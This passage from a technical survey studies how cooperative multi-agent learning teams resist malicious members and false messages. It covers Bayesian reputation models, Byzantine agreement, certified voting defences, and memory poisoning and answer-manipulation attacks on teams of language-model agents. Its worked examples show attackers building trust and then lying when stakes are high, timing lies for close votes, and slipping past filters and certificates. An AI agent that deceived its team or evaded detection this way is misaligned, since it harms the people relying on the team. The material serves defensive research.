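where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X when Z is already known. To decide what to hide, X is one component of an agent's next observation, Y is a teammate's action, and Z is the agent's own action together with the history so far. IBAL sets the components with the highest values to zero. In one StarCraft example, these were the components that showed the other group's units.

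IBAL's attack changes as the team improves. It updates its estimates of who influences whom, and it replaces actions more often once the team wins often enough. But it always aims to cut connections and, unlike the attacker of Xue and colleagues, never learns from the team's losses. An attacker that did might find that leaving a connection in place and making it misleading does more harm than cutting it.

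Lee and colleagues compared hiding information with falsifying it during training. They then disabled one unit at random and measured how often the team won.

| How IBAL attacks observations in training | Eight Marines | Mixed team with a Medivac |
|---|---|---|
| Hides them | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Adds random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Makes harmful changes using gradients | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Hiding information did best, although the results with noise varied a lot between runs. The test favours hiding information because a disabled teammate amounts to missing information. A test with false information might have given a different ranking. The teams learned sensible habits. For example, when the attack drove the Medivac away, injured units walked to it to be healed and then returned to the fight.

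The main test covers random changes, gradient-based changes to observations, two attacks that choose harmful actions, and IBAL's own attack. Lee and colleagues generate these attacks with random seeds not used in training, but they do not describe training a new attacker against the finished team. IBAL held up better than the other methods across these attacks. Some teams trained against a single rival attack did well against it but lost far more often under IBAL's attack. On a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark, IBAL also won more often than the other methods when there was no attack.

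An attack that is too strong can prevent the team from learning. In a StarCraft team of five, IBAL worked best when the smaller group had at most one member, while a team of eight could cope with a smaller group of up to four.

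## What if the team does not know which member is malicious?

Xue and colleagues' detector judges each message separately, so a lie at one step doesn't count against the sender at the next. A team could instead use experience to update how far it trusts each member. But the attacker would then have a reason to behave well for a while, because a lie does more damage when it comes from a trusted member.

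### Types, priors and beliefs

Game theorists model hidden identities with Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) explain in *Reputation Pays* that Harsanyi turned uncertainty about another player's aims into uncertainty about a move by chance. Before play starts, chance assigns each player a type, which here is either honest or malicious. Everyone knows the probabilities of these assignments, called the prior. Each player learns its own type and forms beliefs about the others' types from their actions.

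Beliefs change by Bayes' rule. If b is the belief that a sender is honest, then after message m it becomes

b′ = b P(m | honest) / [ b P(m | honest) + (1 − b) P(m | malicious) ].

The update depends on how likely a malicious sender was to send m, so the team needs some idea of how such a sender behaves. In equilibrium, each side's strategy is best given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.

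### A two-round example

Suppose one car sends another a report in each of two rounds. Trusting a report gains the team 1 point if it is true and loses 3 if it is false, while ignoring it scores 0. If x is the probability that the report is true, trusting it gains x − 3(1 − x) points on average, which is positive only when x is above 3/4. An honest sender always tells the truth, and the prior probability that the sender is honest is 0.6. After each round, the receiver finds out whether the report was true.

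A malicious sender has no reputation to protect in the last round, so it lies. The second report is therefore worth trusting only if the receiver's belief in the sender's honesty has risen from 0.6 to at least 3/4. Whether a true first report can raise it that far depends on how often a malicious sender would have lied in the first round:

| How often a malicious sender lies in round 1 | Chance that the first report is true | Belief in honesty after a true report |
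|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.6 |
| Half the time | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Always | 0.6 | 1 |

If a malicious sender never lies in the first round, the receiver can safely trust the first report but learns nothing from it about whether the sender is malicious, because an honest sender would have sent the same report. If a malicious sender lies half the time, one true report raises the receiver's belief that the sender is honest from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 3/4. The receiver then does equally well by trusting the second report or ignoring it.

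Whether the attacker benefits from lying half the time depends on the stakes in each round. Telling the truth in the first round gives the team 1 point when a lie could have made it lose 3, so waiting leaves the team 4 points better off. A lie in an equally important second round would take back only 3 of those points. Against a receiver that always trusts the first report, the attacker would therefore lie immediately.

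Suppose the second report matters twice as much, so that trusting it gains 2 points or loses 6. If the receiver trusts it with probability q after a true first report, the team gets 1 − 6q points against an attacker that waits and −3 against one that lies immediately. These are equal at q = 2/3. In the resulting equilibrium, the malicious sender lies in the first round half the time, and the receiver always trusts the first report and trusts the second two-thirds of the time. The team then gains 1 + 2 × 2/3, or about 2.33 points, with an honest sender and loses 3 with a malicious one, so the average is 0.2.

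With equal stakes, a malicious sender still builds some trust in equilibrium because the receiver is warier at first. The receiver trusts the first report only three-quarters of the time, and a malicious sender tells the truth in that round with probability 3/8. The team's average falls to 0.15.

### Building a reputation and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his models, only actions can demonstrate reliability, so an agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel finds that an agent benefits from building such a reputation, and he describes when it benefits from exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg explain that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend to gain more opportunities later. According to Bils, Judd and Smith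 (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, agents in models of this kind typically build trust before exploiting it, and exploitation destroys the trust.

Salonen and Wiberg work through a five-period example, adapted from the analysis in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). In each period a board hires either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or a more efficient one. The efficient candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he shares its preferences. If there were only one period, it would hire the safe candidate.

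Over five periods, the board hires the efficient candidate for at least the first four. Even if he is disloyal, he follows the board's policy for the first three periods, as a loyal candidate would, so the board's belief that he is loyal stays at 1/3. In the fourth period, a disloyal candidate defects half the time. If he doesn't defect, the belief rises to 1/2, and the board tosses a coin to choose between the two candidates for the last period. If he is disloyal and is hired again, he defects for certain.

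The board benefits from not knowing. Against a disloyal candidate, it averages about 3.9 points over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from hiring the safe candidate every time. But this game is not zero-sum, because the disloyal candidate also gains from holding the job. That gives him a reason to behave well that a purely malicious agent lacks.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker loses whatever the team gains from a true message, so it will build trust only if a later lie does enough extra harm to make up for that loss. This condition is easy to meet at the junction, because true reports about a nearly empty road help the team very little, while a lie when the junction is crowded can cause a crash. A long record of true reports on quiet roads would therefore be little evidence that a car is honest.

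### What suspicion costs

Suspicion lowers the team's score even when nobody attacks. In the example with doubled stakes, the team would earn 3 points if the receiver knew the sender was honest. When the receiver doesn't know this, a team with an honest sender earns only 2.33, because the receiver ignores a third of the sender's second reports.

A malicious sender is harder to identify when honest senders also make mistakes. *The Confidence Game*, a 2026 paper on delegating decisions to AI, defines a sender's type by both honesty and ability. Suppose that an honest car's sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a malicious sender still lies half the time in the first round. A true first report then raises the receiver's belief that the sender is honest only to 0.73. That belief must be at least 0.83 before the second report is worth trusting, since even an honest report may be wrong.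 A false first report lowers the belief to 0.23 instead of zero, because it could have been an honest mistake.

Suspicion can also change what honest agents say. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an advisor who has the same preferences as the person she advises but might be mistaken for someone biased towards one decision. She has a reason to lie so that she doesn't look biased, and if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information at all. Similarly, if malicious cars often report phantom vehicles, an honest car might not report a real one so that others will believe its later reports.

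Agents may also hold back because of who is listening. In the model of Bils and colleagues, a target sends messages that a hidden spy may be able to read. The target wants to mislead the spy but incurs a penalty c for each untrue message. In a team, this penalty could represent the harm to honest listeners. If the probability that the spy is listening is no higher than c, the target always tells the truth. If the target is certain that the spy is listening, it tells the truth with probability (1 + c)/2. At c = 0.2 this is 60 per cent, which makes its messages only slightly more informative than a coin toss. A listening spy therefore waits, and sometimes ignores what it has learned, so that the target will speak more openly.

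### Training a team to form beliefs

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to trained teams. In a Byzantine failure, a member may do anything, and the others do not know which member has failed. At the start of each episode, each agent randomly receives a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for malicious, and keeps it until the episode ends. Each episode allows one attacker, which controls the malicious agent's actions.

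Let θ be the list of types, V_θ the expected return given those types, and H an agent's history of observations and actions. Li and colleagues distinguish two objectives for the team's policy π:

ex ante: max_π Σ_θ p(θ) min V_θ

ex interim: max_π Σ_θ p(θ | H) min V_θ

The ex ante and ex interim versions both take the minimum over what the attacker might do. The ex ante version weights the possible types by the prior throughout the episode, while the ex interim version weights them by beliefs updated with Bayes' rule. Suppose four agents are equally likely to be malicious, and one walks away from a fight. The ex ante version still assigns each agent a probability of 1/4, while the ex interim version assigns a higher probability to the one that left.

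The contrast is partly a matter of definition, because a plan made before the episode can specify what to do after every possible history and so include the same updates. The receiver's strategy in the two-round example is such a plan. The practical advantage of an explicit belief is that the policy doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to summarise the evidence.

Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games if agents can randomise. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst attacker. The second proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, but a malicious sender that behaves exactly like an honest one leaves the belief where it started, no matter how long this lasts. The attacker does no harm during the imitation, but it may need only one moment to cause harm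 afterwards, and a junction episode lasts only 40 steps.

A deployed agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because it does not know the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels, and give this estimate to the policy as an input. The attacker learns faster than the defender, as in Liu and colleagues' timescale separation. Under certain assumptions about the learning process, training converges to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1, but Li and colleagues have no general guarantee for finite training.

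The experiments tested the method, EIR-MAPPO, on a small matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four Marines against three. In the hardest test, the team's policies were fixed after training, and an attacker trained to do as much damage as possible took over each member in turn. In all three games, EIR-MAPPO's return was close to the maximum achievable under attack and matched the return of a version that was told which member was malicious. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary training.

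The other tests used random actions, small harmful changes to one agent's observations, and attackers trained against other algorithms. Averaged over a broad range of threats, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by a modest 5.81 per cent in the matrix game and 5.88 per cent in foraging, and by 25.45 per cent in StarCraft. Some rival methods occasionally scored higher in the matrix game, which Li and colleagues attribute to chance.

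### From harmful actions to false messages

Some actions of Li and colleagues' malicious agents mislead teammates as false messages would, although these agents do not send messages. In one StarCraft battle, a malicious Marine advanced towards the enemy. Two half-healthy teammates, trained with the ex ante method, retreated as if an ally were coming to help. Their retreat exposed a weaker teammate, which the enemy eliminated.

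The formal model extends easily to communication, since an attacker could replace an agent's messages instead of its actions. The test results are less applicable, because a Marine that stops fighting gives its teammates evidence at every step, whereas a false report about a place nobody else can see may never be contradicted. Teammates would therefore probably take longer to identify an agent that sends false messages. The ease of detecting harmful actions may explain why the method closely matched the version given the true types.

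EIR-MAPPO also withstood changes to observations that it had not encountered in training. According to Li and colleagues, this is because an attack on observations does harm by changing an agent's actions, and the team has already learned to handle changed actions. A false message to one receiver works similarly. But a false broadcast can make several honest agents act wrongly at once, which a model with a single malicious actor does not cover. The broadcast could also lead the team to suspect the deceived agents.

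### Finding allies without alerting the attacker

Honest agents could more easily identify the malicious one if they could share information without it. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) studies this problem in games such as Mafia, where an informed minority hides inside an uninformed majority. In the paper's equilibrium, the honest players choose the joint strategy that does best against adversaries who know it and respond as harmfully as possible.

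The order of commitment matters here, unlike in the earlier game between an attacker and a defender with two filters. If the adversaries had to commit first, the honest players could agree on a passphrase that the adversaries did not know and identify each other in the first round, so the roles would not stay hidden. Carminati and colleagues therefore make the honest side commit first.

In one example, three players, two honest and one malicious, talk and then elect a winner by majority vote. The honest players win if the group elects one of them. They can achieve this at most two-thirds of the time, because the malicious player can behave like an honest one.

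Now suppose the honest players' role cards carry two different labels, X and Y, and both players announce their labels. If the malicious player announces X, there are two Xs, so the group elects the player who announced Y. If it announces Y, the group elects the player who announced X. If it announces anything else, it exposes itself. The honest side therefore wins in every case. A robot team could use secret credentials in the same way, but only if the malicious member never received one. An attacker that later took over an honest robot would also get that robot's credential.

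Private channels help as well. In another game, one of n players is malicious, all choose 0 or 1 at once, and the honest side wins only if all n choices match. With ten players, the honest side's chance of winning is 1 in 512 without communication. Public discussion doesn't improve this, because the malicious player hears everything and then chooses the less likely number. Private messages raise the chance to 1 in 11, because the honest players can guess who the malicious player is and agree on a number without that player.

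Carminati and colleagues also calculate the most that hidden roles can reduce the honest side's value. In the worst game, publishing the roles would multiply that value by 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely assignment of roles. For ten players who are equally likely to be malicious, the factor is 10 with one adversary and 45 with two.

An algorithm can find the value of the game in time polynomial in the game's size if private messages are available, the number of players is fixed, and the adversaries are coordinated and in a strict minority. The honest players report truthfully to a trusted mediator, which recommends actions to everyone. A cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator. The team loses nothing by reporting truthfully here, so a team that designs its communication jointly can avoid the problem that Morris describes. Carminati and colleagues used this method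 to solve the five- and six-player versions of the board game Avalon exactly. However, they relied on simplifications specific to Avalon, and the game tree of a StarCraft battle would be far too large to solve this way. Without private messages, the problem is NP-hard even for a fixed number of players.

### When the prior is wrong

In all these models, the team knows how likely its members are to be malicious, but a real team has to guess. The next table shows the average return in the two-round example with doubled stakes. Each column is the best policy for one prior, and each row is the true probability that the sender is honest. The attacker knows the policy and responds to it.

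| True probability of honesty | Policy for 0.3: ignore both reports | Policy for 0.6: trust the first, then the second two-thirds of the time | Policy for 0.9: trust both unless the first is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A team that overestimates how honest its members are can do worse than one that ignores every message. Experience doesn't reliably correct this error, because the attacker facing the most trusting policy tells the truth at first and lies only when the stakes are higher.

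A prior of zero is worse still, because Bayes' rule can never raise it. This is why Li and colleagues' result requires every type to have a positive prior. Suppose a team of three assigns zero probability to having two malicious members, but two members do lie and contradict the honest one. The team will conclude that the honest agent is lying, and further lies from the other two will only reinforce that conclusion.

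A learned belief can also be wrong about how a malicious agent behaves. Li and colleagues' network learns from the attackers in its training, so a new attacker may find malicious behaviour that the network classifies as honest, just as Xue and colleagues' retrained attacker found gaps in their filter. The receiver's equilibrium policy in the two-round example avoids this weakness because it averages at least 0.2 however the malicious sender behaves, as long as the prior of 0.6 is right.

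A team that also assumed the worst about the prior would treat every sender as malicious and ignore all reports. A less drastic option is to plan for the lowest probability of honesty that the team considers plausible. If the team is confident that the probability is at least 0.6, the middle policy guarantees it an average of 0.2. If the true probability is 0.9, the team earns 1.8, 0.4 less than it could have earned had it known.

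## Can a proof of robustness end the race?

The defences described so far depend on how well the defender has anticipated the attacker, through either training opponents or a prior. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a defence's behaviour stays within stated bounds under every attack of a stated kind, so the defender doesn't have to find the worst attack first. Sun and colleagues devised what they believe is the first certified defence against false messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their defence relies on the threat model's assumption that each receiver gets at most C false messages per step.

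### Voting over small sets of messages

In the ablated message ensemble (AME), at each training step an agent sees only k randomly chosen messages of the N − 1 sent to it, and learns to act on those and its own observations. Training requires no attacker.

After training, the agent runs the same policy once for every possible set of k messages, and each run proposes an action. If the actions are discrete, such as "gas" and "brake", the agent takes the one proposed most often. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of the proposals for each component.

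With ten cars and k = 2, each car receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, the seven honest ones form 21 pairs, and the other 15 pairs each contain at least one false message. In the worst case, the attacker controls the proposals from those 15 pairs, but it cannot influence the other 21.

Let B(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are B(N − 1, k) sets in all, and B(N − 1 − C, k) of them are clean. For the median, AME requires that more than half be clean:

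B(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ B(N − 1, k).

The example meets this condition because 21 is more than 18. If more than half the numbers in a list are clean, the median lies between the smallest and largest clean numbers, however extreme the others are.

For a vote, the winning action needs more votes than there are contaminated sets:

votes for the winner > B(N − 1, k) − B(N − 1 − C, k).

In the example, the winner needs more than 15 votes. The contaminated pairs can supply at most 15, so at least one clean pair must have voted for the winner. The agent can check this condition at every step by counting votes.

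With three false messages, only 15 pairs are clean and 21 are contaminated. The median condition fails, and a winner would need at least 22 votes, which no action can get without the attacker's help. A smaller k tolerates more false messages:

| Messages per set (k) | Number of sets | Most false messages the median condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |
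| 5 or more | at most 126 | 0 |

The proof depends on the number of contaminated sets, not on how the attacker chooses its messages. Retraining the attacker changes the outputs from those sets but not their number, so the certificate covers attackers that know the network's weights, work together or switch channels at every step. The value of a game is a different kind of guarantee, because estimating it requires searching for attacks, and the search may miss the worst one.

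### What exactly the proof guarantees

For discrete actions, AME guarantees that the agent takes an action its policy would have chosen given some set of k honest messages. If both conditions hold at every step, the return under attack is at least what the policy would earn without an attack if the randomly chosen messages were always the least helpful ones.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a car approaches the junction and cannot see another car that is about to cross its path. A pair of messages leads it to brake if either message reports the crossing car, and otherwise to drive on. Two of the nine messages are false, and the attacker uses the 15 pairs that contain at least one of them to vote for "gas".

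| Honest cars that report the crossing car | Votes for "brake" | Clean votes for "gas" | All votes for "gas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 of 7 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 of 7 | 20 | 1 | 16 |

The car is certain to brake only if at least five of the seven honest cars report the danger. If only three report it, "gas" wins by 21 votes to 15 and the cars may crash. The certificate still holds, because six clean pairs also favoured "gas". The bound on the return also holds, because the lowest return without an attack is taken over episodes that include those in which the random choice left out every warning.

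The vote can also fail when every message is honest. If only two of the nine messages report the crossing car, "gas" wins by 21 to 15. AME therefore needs the honest messages to overlap, and it can discard a true warning that only one or two agents can give.

Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the bound on the return by running the trained policy without an attack. But ordinary runs will rarely draw the least helpful messages at every step, so the lowest return they produce may be well above the true bound.

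For continuous actions, the guarantee is that each component of the action lies within the range of the clean proposals. This is reassuring if some clean pairs suggest driving at 40 mph and others at 50. It is much less reassuring if there is an obstacle ahead and 11 clean pairs suggest steering left while 10 suggest steering right. If the attacker's 15 pairs all suggest going straight, the median action is to go straight, and the car hits the obstacle.

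The bound on the return for continuous actions is

lowest value under attack ≥ V − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here V is the policy's value without an attack, V_max is the largest absolute value that any policy can have, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, and ε_P measures how much the choice between them can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (no change) to 2 (no overlap). In a simulation with no randomness, even slightly different accelerations always lead to different positions, so ε_P is 2. At the usual discount factors, the bound then falls below the worst possible return, so the guarantee on actions is the useful part for such tasks.

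### Tests against learned attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents each look for food of their own colour, and an agent that spots another's food tells it where the food is. An agent loses half a point per step until it has eaten all its food, and one point each time it touches poison. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products and tell each other what their customers requested. In the third task, nine agents see small patches of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, exchange learned messages for five steps, and then identify the digit.

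In the first two tasks, the adaptive attacker learned with PPO and targeted a single victim. The AME agents used pairs of messages, the largest sets for which the guarantee covers two false messages. With nine agents, a thin majority of the pairs, 15 of 28, contain no false message.

With one or two false messages, AME earned about as much as it did without an attack. With three, which the guarantee doesn't cover, it still earned more than either an agent with no defence or an agent trained against a learning attacker. In the digit task, learned attacks badly misled both of those agents, but AME still performed well.

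The failure of adversarial training is perhaps the more surprising result. In FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues trained the agent and the attacker in turn for ten iterations, yet the agent ended up no more robust than one with no defence. Under strong attacks, both sometimes earned less than an agent trained to act without messages. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent could not adapt because there were many senders, it didn't know which of them were lying, and the lies could be large. Training the agent and the attacker in turn may also have contributed. Adversarial training did help in the tests of ADMAC, but those attackers did not learn.

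Voting explains only part of AME's success. In one experiment with two false messages, the agent used a single random pair of messages at each step, so there was no vote. This agent did worse than the full version but still earned much more than an undefended agent. In that task, a random pair contains no false message 54 per cent of the time, which suggests that reading fewer messages gives some of the protection.

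Reading fewer messages also has a drawback, because each proposal rests on less information. Sun and colleagues found that larger sets gave a higher reward without an attack and a lower one with an attack. AME also needs a lot of computation for large teams. With 30 agents and sets of five, it would have to run its network 118,755 times per step. It can use a random sample of the sets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability at each step. If that probability is 99 per cent, the chance that the guarantee holds throughout a 40-step episode is about 67 per cent.

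### Where an adaptive attacker would turn

AME's guarantee fails if the attacker takes over even one channel more than the defender planned for, so an attacker can try to take over more channels. If the attacker alters each message independently with probability 0.2, as in the earlier example, more than two of the nine messages are false in about 26 per cent of steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to guarantees that assume a fixed, known number of compromised agents, because an infection can spread from one agent to the next while the system is running.

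The attacker can also wait for a close vote, using timing methods like those of Standen and colleagues. Against AME, the best time to attack would be when honest messages point to different actions, because the attacker's votes can then decide between them without breaking the guarantee.

Sun and colleagues propose an extension that would give the attacker another way to attack. The agent works out which action each message alone would lead to, and removes messages whose actions are far from the median. Their experiment supports the idea, since the two compromised senders did stand out from the six honest ones. With 30 agents and three false messages, removing one false message raises the largest permissible set from five messages to eight. But if the attacker tricks the agent into removing an honest message instead, only about 35 per cent of the sets of eight are clean, and the guarantee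 is lost.

The proof covers only attacks on messages, so a malicious car can still drive into the others. It also applies to one agent at a time, while the rest follow fixed policies. In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, no agent's actions affect another's, so these tests could not show what happens when one misled agent ruins a joint effort.

### When honest agents must act together

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this same problem using the example of generals who must all attack or all retreat and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may tell different generals different things. The loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

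The argument begins with three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant says the order was "retreat". Either the commander gave them different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. He must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who hears "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently. Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what orders they received and each follow the majority.

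With ten agents, this bound allows at most three traitors, whereas AME with single messages allows four false messages out of nine. The two results don't conflict, because AME doesn't require honest agents to choose the same action. An honest agent may take an action that some honest message supports and still attack alone.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit, because a commander who signs two different orders reveals that he is a traitor. But a signed report can still be false, since a malicious car can sign a false position and send it to everyone. Lamport and colleagues likewise note that when a sensor is faulty, agreement only ensures that every processor uses the same input, even if that input is meaningless.

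*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the problem, since many team tasks don't need every agent. In its version, the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem, either at least q honest agents act together or none does. Suppose five honest agents and one attacker share a task that needs three agents, and three of the honest agents propose to act. In each round, an agent keeps proposing only if it counts at least q + t proposals, where t is the number of attackers. The threshold here is four, so the three agents continue only if the attacker also proposes. In the final round, three proposals are enough to act.

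The attacker can withhold its proposal from one agent, which then drops out. If the decision comes next, the other two each count three proposals, including the attacker's, and act without enough support. If another round comes first, they fall short of four proposals and give up safely. The attack therefore works only if the attacker guesses which round is last, and a trusted random source keeps that secret until the last round arrives.

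The probability of such a failure is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. Mao and colleagues used at most five rounds in their experiments. If the number ranges from one to five, the most likely number has a probability of at least 20 per cent, so the proof alone guarantees at most an 80 per cent chance of safety in the vulnerable cases.

Mao and colleagues say their protocol can tolerate up to 50 per cent malicious agents, compared with 33 per cent for ordinary Byzantine agreement, but the actual limit depends on how many agents the task needs. To guarantee a full set of honest proposers, a team needs at least q + t honest members, where q is the number of agents the task needs and t is the number of attackers. A team of ten can therefore tolerate four attackers if the task needs two agents, three if it needs four, and two if it needs six, which is fewer than the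 three that ordinary Byzantine agreement tolerates.

They froze the trained teams and then trained attackers to do as much damage as possible through messages. The next table shows each team's performance under attack as a percentage of its performance without an attack. A dash means training did not converge.

| Task (honest agents, number needed, attackers) | IBGP | Alternating training | AME | ADMAC |
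|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting, one prey (4, 2, 1) | 96.1 | 0 | 62.4 | 25.6 |
| Hunting, two prey (5, 2, 1) | 97.9 | 3.7 | 42.6 | 14.0 |
| Hunting, four prey (20, 2, 2) | 100 | 0 | 79.3 | – |
| Hunting, one prey (20, 4, 2) | 100 | 16.5 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Hallway (3, 2, 1) | 96.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Hallway (10, 5, 2) | 100 | – | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| StarCraft, Banelings (4, 3, 1) | 98.4 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 64.5 |
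| StarCraft, Zealots (3, 2, 1) | 51.5 | 6.2 | – | – |

The original evaluations of R-MACRL and ADMAC lacked this kind of test. Alternating training does very badly in it, and ADMAC loses much of its performance once the attacker can learn. However, Mao and colleagues used their own implementation of alternating training, without the message filter of Xue and colleagues, so we can infer little about R-MACRL from its results.

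AME's poor result in the smaller Hallway task is more revealing, because it shows how an attacker can choose an agent's action without violating AME's guarantee. Each honest agent receives three messages, one of them false, and AME counts each message as one vote. If the two honest messages favour different actions, the attacker can use the false one to break the tie. The winning action then has two votes, more than the one the attacker controls, so the guarantee still holds. The attacker can also push two agents in different directions, which makes them fail when they must arrive together. Mao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that more than one action may have majority support.

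The larger Hallway result is a less fair test. Mao and colleagues used sets of four messages, and only 126 of the 330 possible sets are clean, so AME's guarantee did not apply. Sets of three would have met the median condition.

IBGP works only for tasks with a specific target that agents can agree to act on. Waiting for agreement is also risky in the Zealot task, where the enemy shoots from a distance, and the team kept only about half its performance there.

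### Certificates from 2026

Recent certificates extend these ideas, but they all still assume limits on what the attacker can do. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) proves lower bounds on a measure of return that penalises risk. These bounds cover small changes to an agent's observations, not arbitrary false messages. Training the agent to avoid risk generally improved the bounds, but too much caution made them worse.

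*SMSR* (2026) uses the same count as AME to protect the stored memories of a language-model agent. The agent repeatedly draws k entries from the m it has retrieved, reaches a verdict from each draw, and takes the majority. If t of the m entries are false, a draw is clean with probability B(m − t, k) / B(m, k). More draws make a false majority less likely only if this probability is above one half, which is also AME's median condition. If two of nine entries are false and the agent makes 15 draws of two entries each, the bound on the chance of a false majority is still about 25 per cent.

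In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) present SecMAS, a rule for protecting teams of language models that answer the same question. SecMAS converts each answer into a vector and selects the one most similar to a sufficiently large subset of the others. They prove a lower limit on how similar the chosen answer is to the correct one, and an upper limit on how similar it is to an answer the attacker wants. SecMAS also withstood attacks optimised against it. The rationale is that most agents are honest and that honest answers resemble each other more than they resemble false ones. However, similarity is an imperfect measure of correctness, since two answers can use nearly the same words and differ on a crucial fact.

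Proofs about agreement also assume that honest agents follow the protocol. Mao and colleagues suggest that language-model agents could learn the protocol from a simple prompt, and that any agent that fails to follow it would count as malicious. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found that groups of such agents did not reliably reach valid agreement even with no attacker present, and that larger groups did worse. If honest mistakes count as attacks, a group could exceed the number of malicious agents the proof allows before any real attacker joins.

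## How far can a measured robustness figure be trusted?

The true worst case for a defence is its return against the most harmful attack possible. Experiments report its return against the most harmful attack that training happened to find. If ξ̂ is that attack and ζ is the defence, then

min_ξ U(ξ, ζ) ≤ U(ξ̂, ζ).

Apart from sampling error, measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, because the worst possible attack does at least as much damage as the attacks tested. A high score may be due to a good defence or to a poor attacker, as when the search in the invented game missed attack c.

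### How much a trained attacker can miss

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to look for the worst case. The method freezes the player under test and trains an attacker to beat it. The attacker combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, and can consult the frozen player's policy as it searches. Its winnings give a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

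In small games a computer can calculate exploitability exactly, so Timbers and colleagues could check how much of it their attacker missed. In Leduc poker, a neural-network attacker found 86 per cent of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, and 93 per cent for a trained player. They then tested the attacker in two-player Texas hold'em with simplified betting, against three naive players whose exploitability they could work out by hand. For comparison, they ran local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written rule. The table shows the share of the exploitability that each method found.

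| Player under test | Learned attacker | Local best response | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% | 98.9% |

Each method missed about a third of one player's exploitability, but for each player, the better method never missed much more than 1 per cent. Local best response did well against the player that always calls because its rule assumes that the opponent will always call. The weaknesses an attacker misses depend on how it searches, so two different kinds of attacker can reveal more weaknesses than two copies of the same kind.

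A search can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and saved versions of it along the way. Their attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates, but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. Even the full program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above its level 5 setting, so the attacker's failure doesn't show that the later versions were robust. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their attacker never won a game against them, and so had nothing to learn from. The same could happen to an attacker that sends false messages. If a filter repairs all its early attempts, they all earn the same reward, and the attacker has no basis for choosing which to build on.

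A strong player is not necessarily a harmful attacker. In Leduc poker, a player close to equilibrium won only 30 per cent of what it could have won from a weak opponent. The invented game shows why. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture of a and b. Filter A, filter B and the 40/60 mixture each score 6 points against it, although their worst cases are 3, 4 and 6 respectively. A test against that strategy would rate all three defences as equal. R-MACRL's published figures seem to come from a test of this kind.

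### Better-aimed false messages

Earlier attacks on messages also left room for improvement. Standen and colleagues point out that most of them chose which messages to alter, and when, more or less arbitrarily. Their own attacker knows the victim's network, so it can calculate how sensitive the victim is to each message. For victim i and sender j, the score is

P(i, j) = Σ_k | ∂L / ∂m_ijk |,

where m_ijk is component k of the message and L is the attacker's measure of success. The attacker alters the messages with the highest scores, picks the victim whose top messages have the largest total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold.

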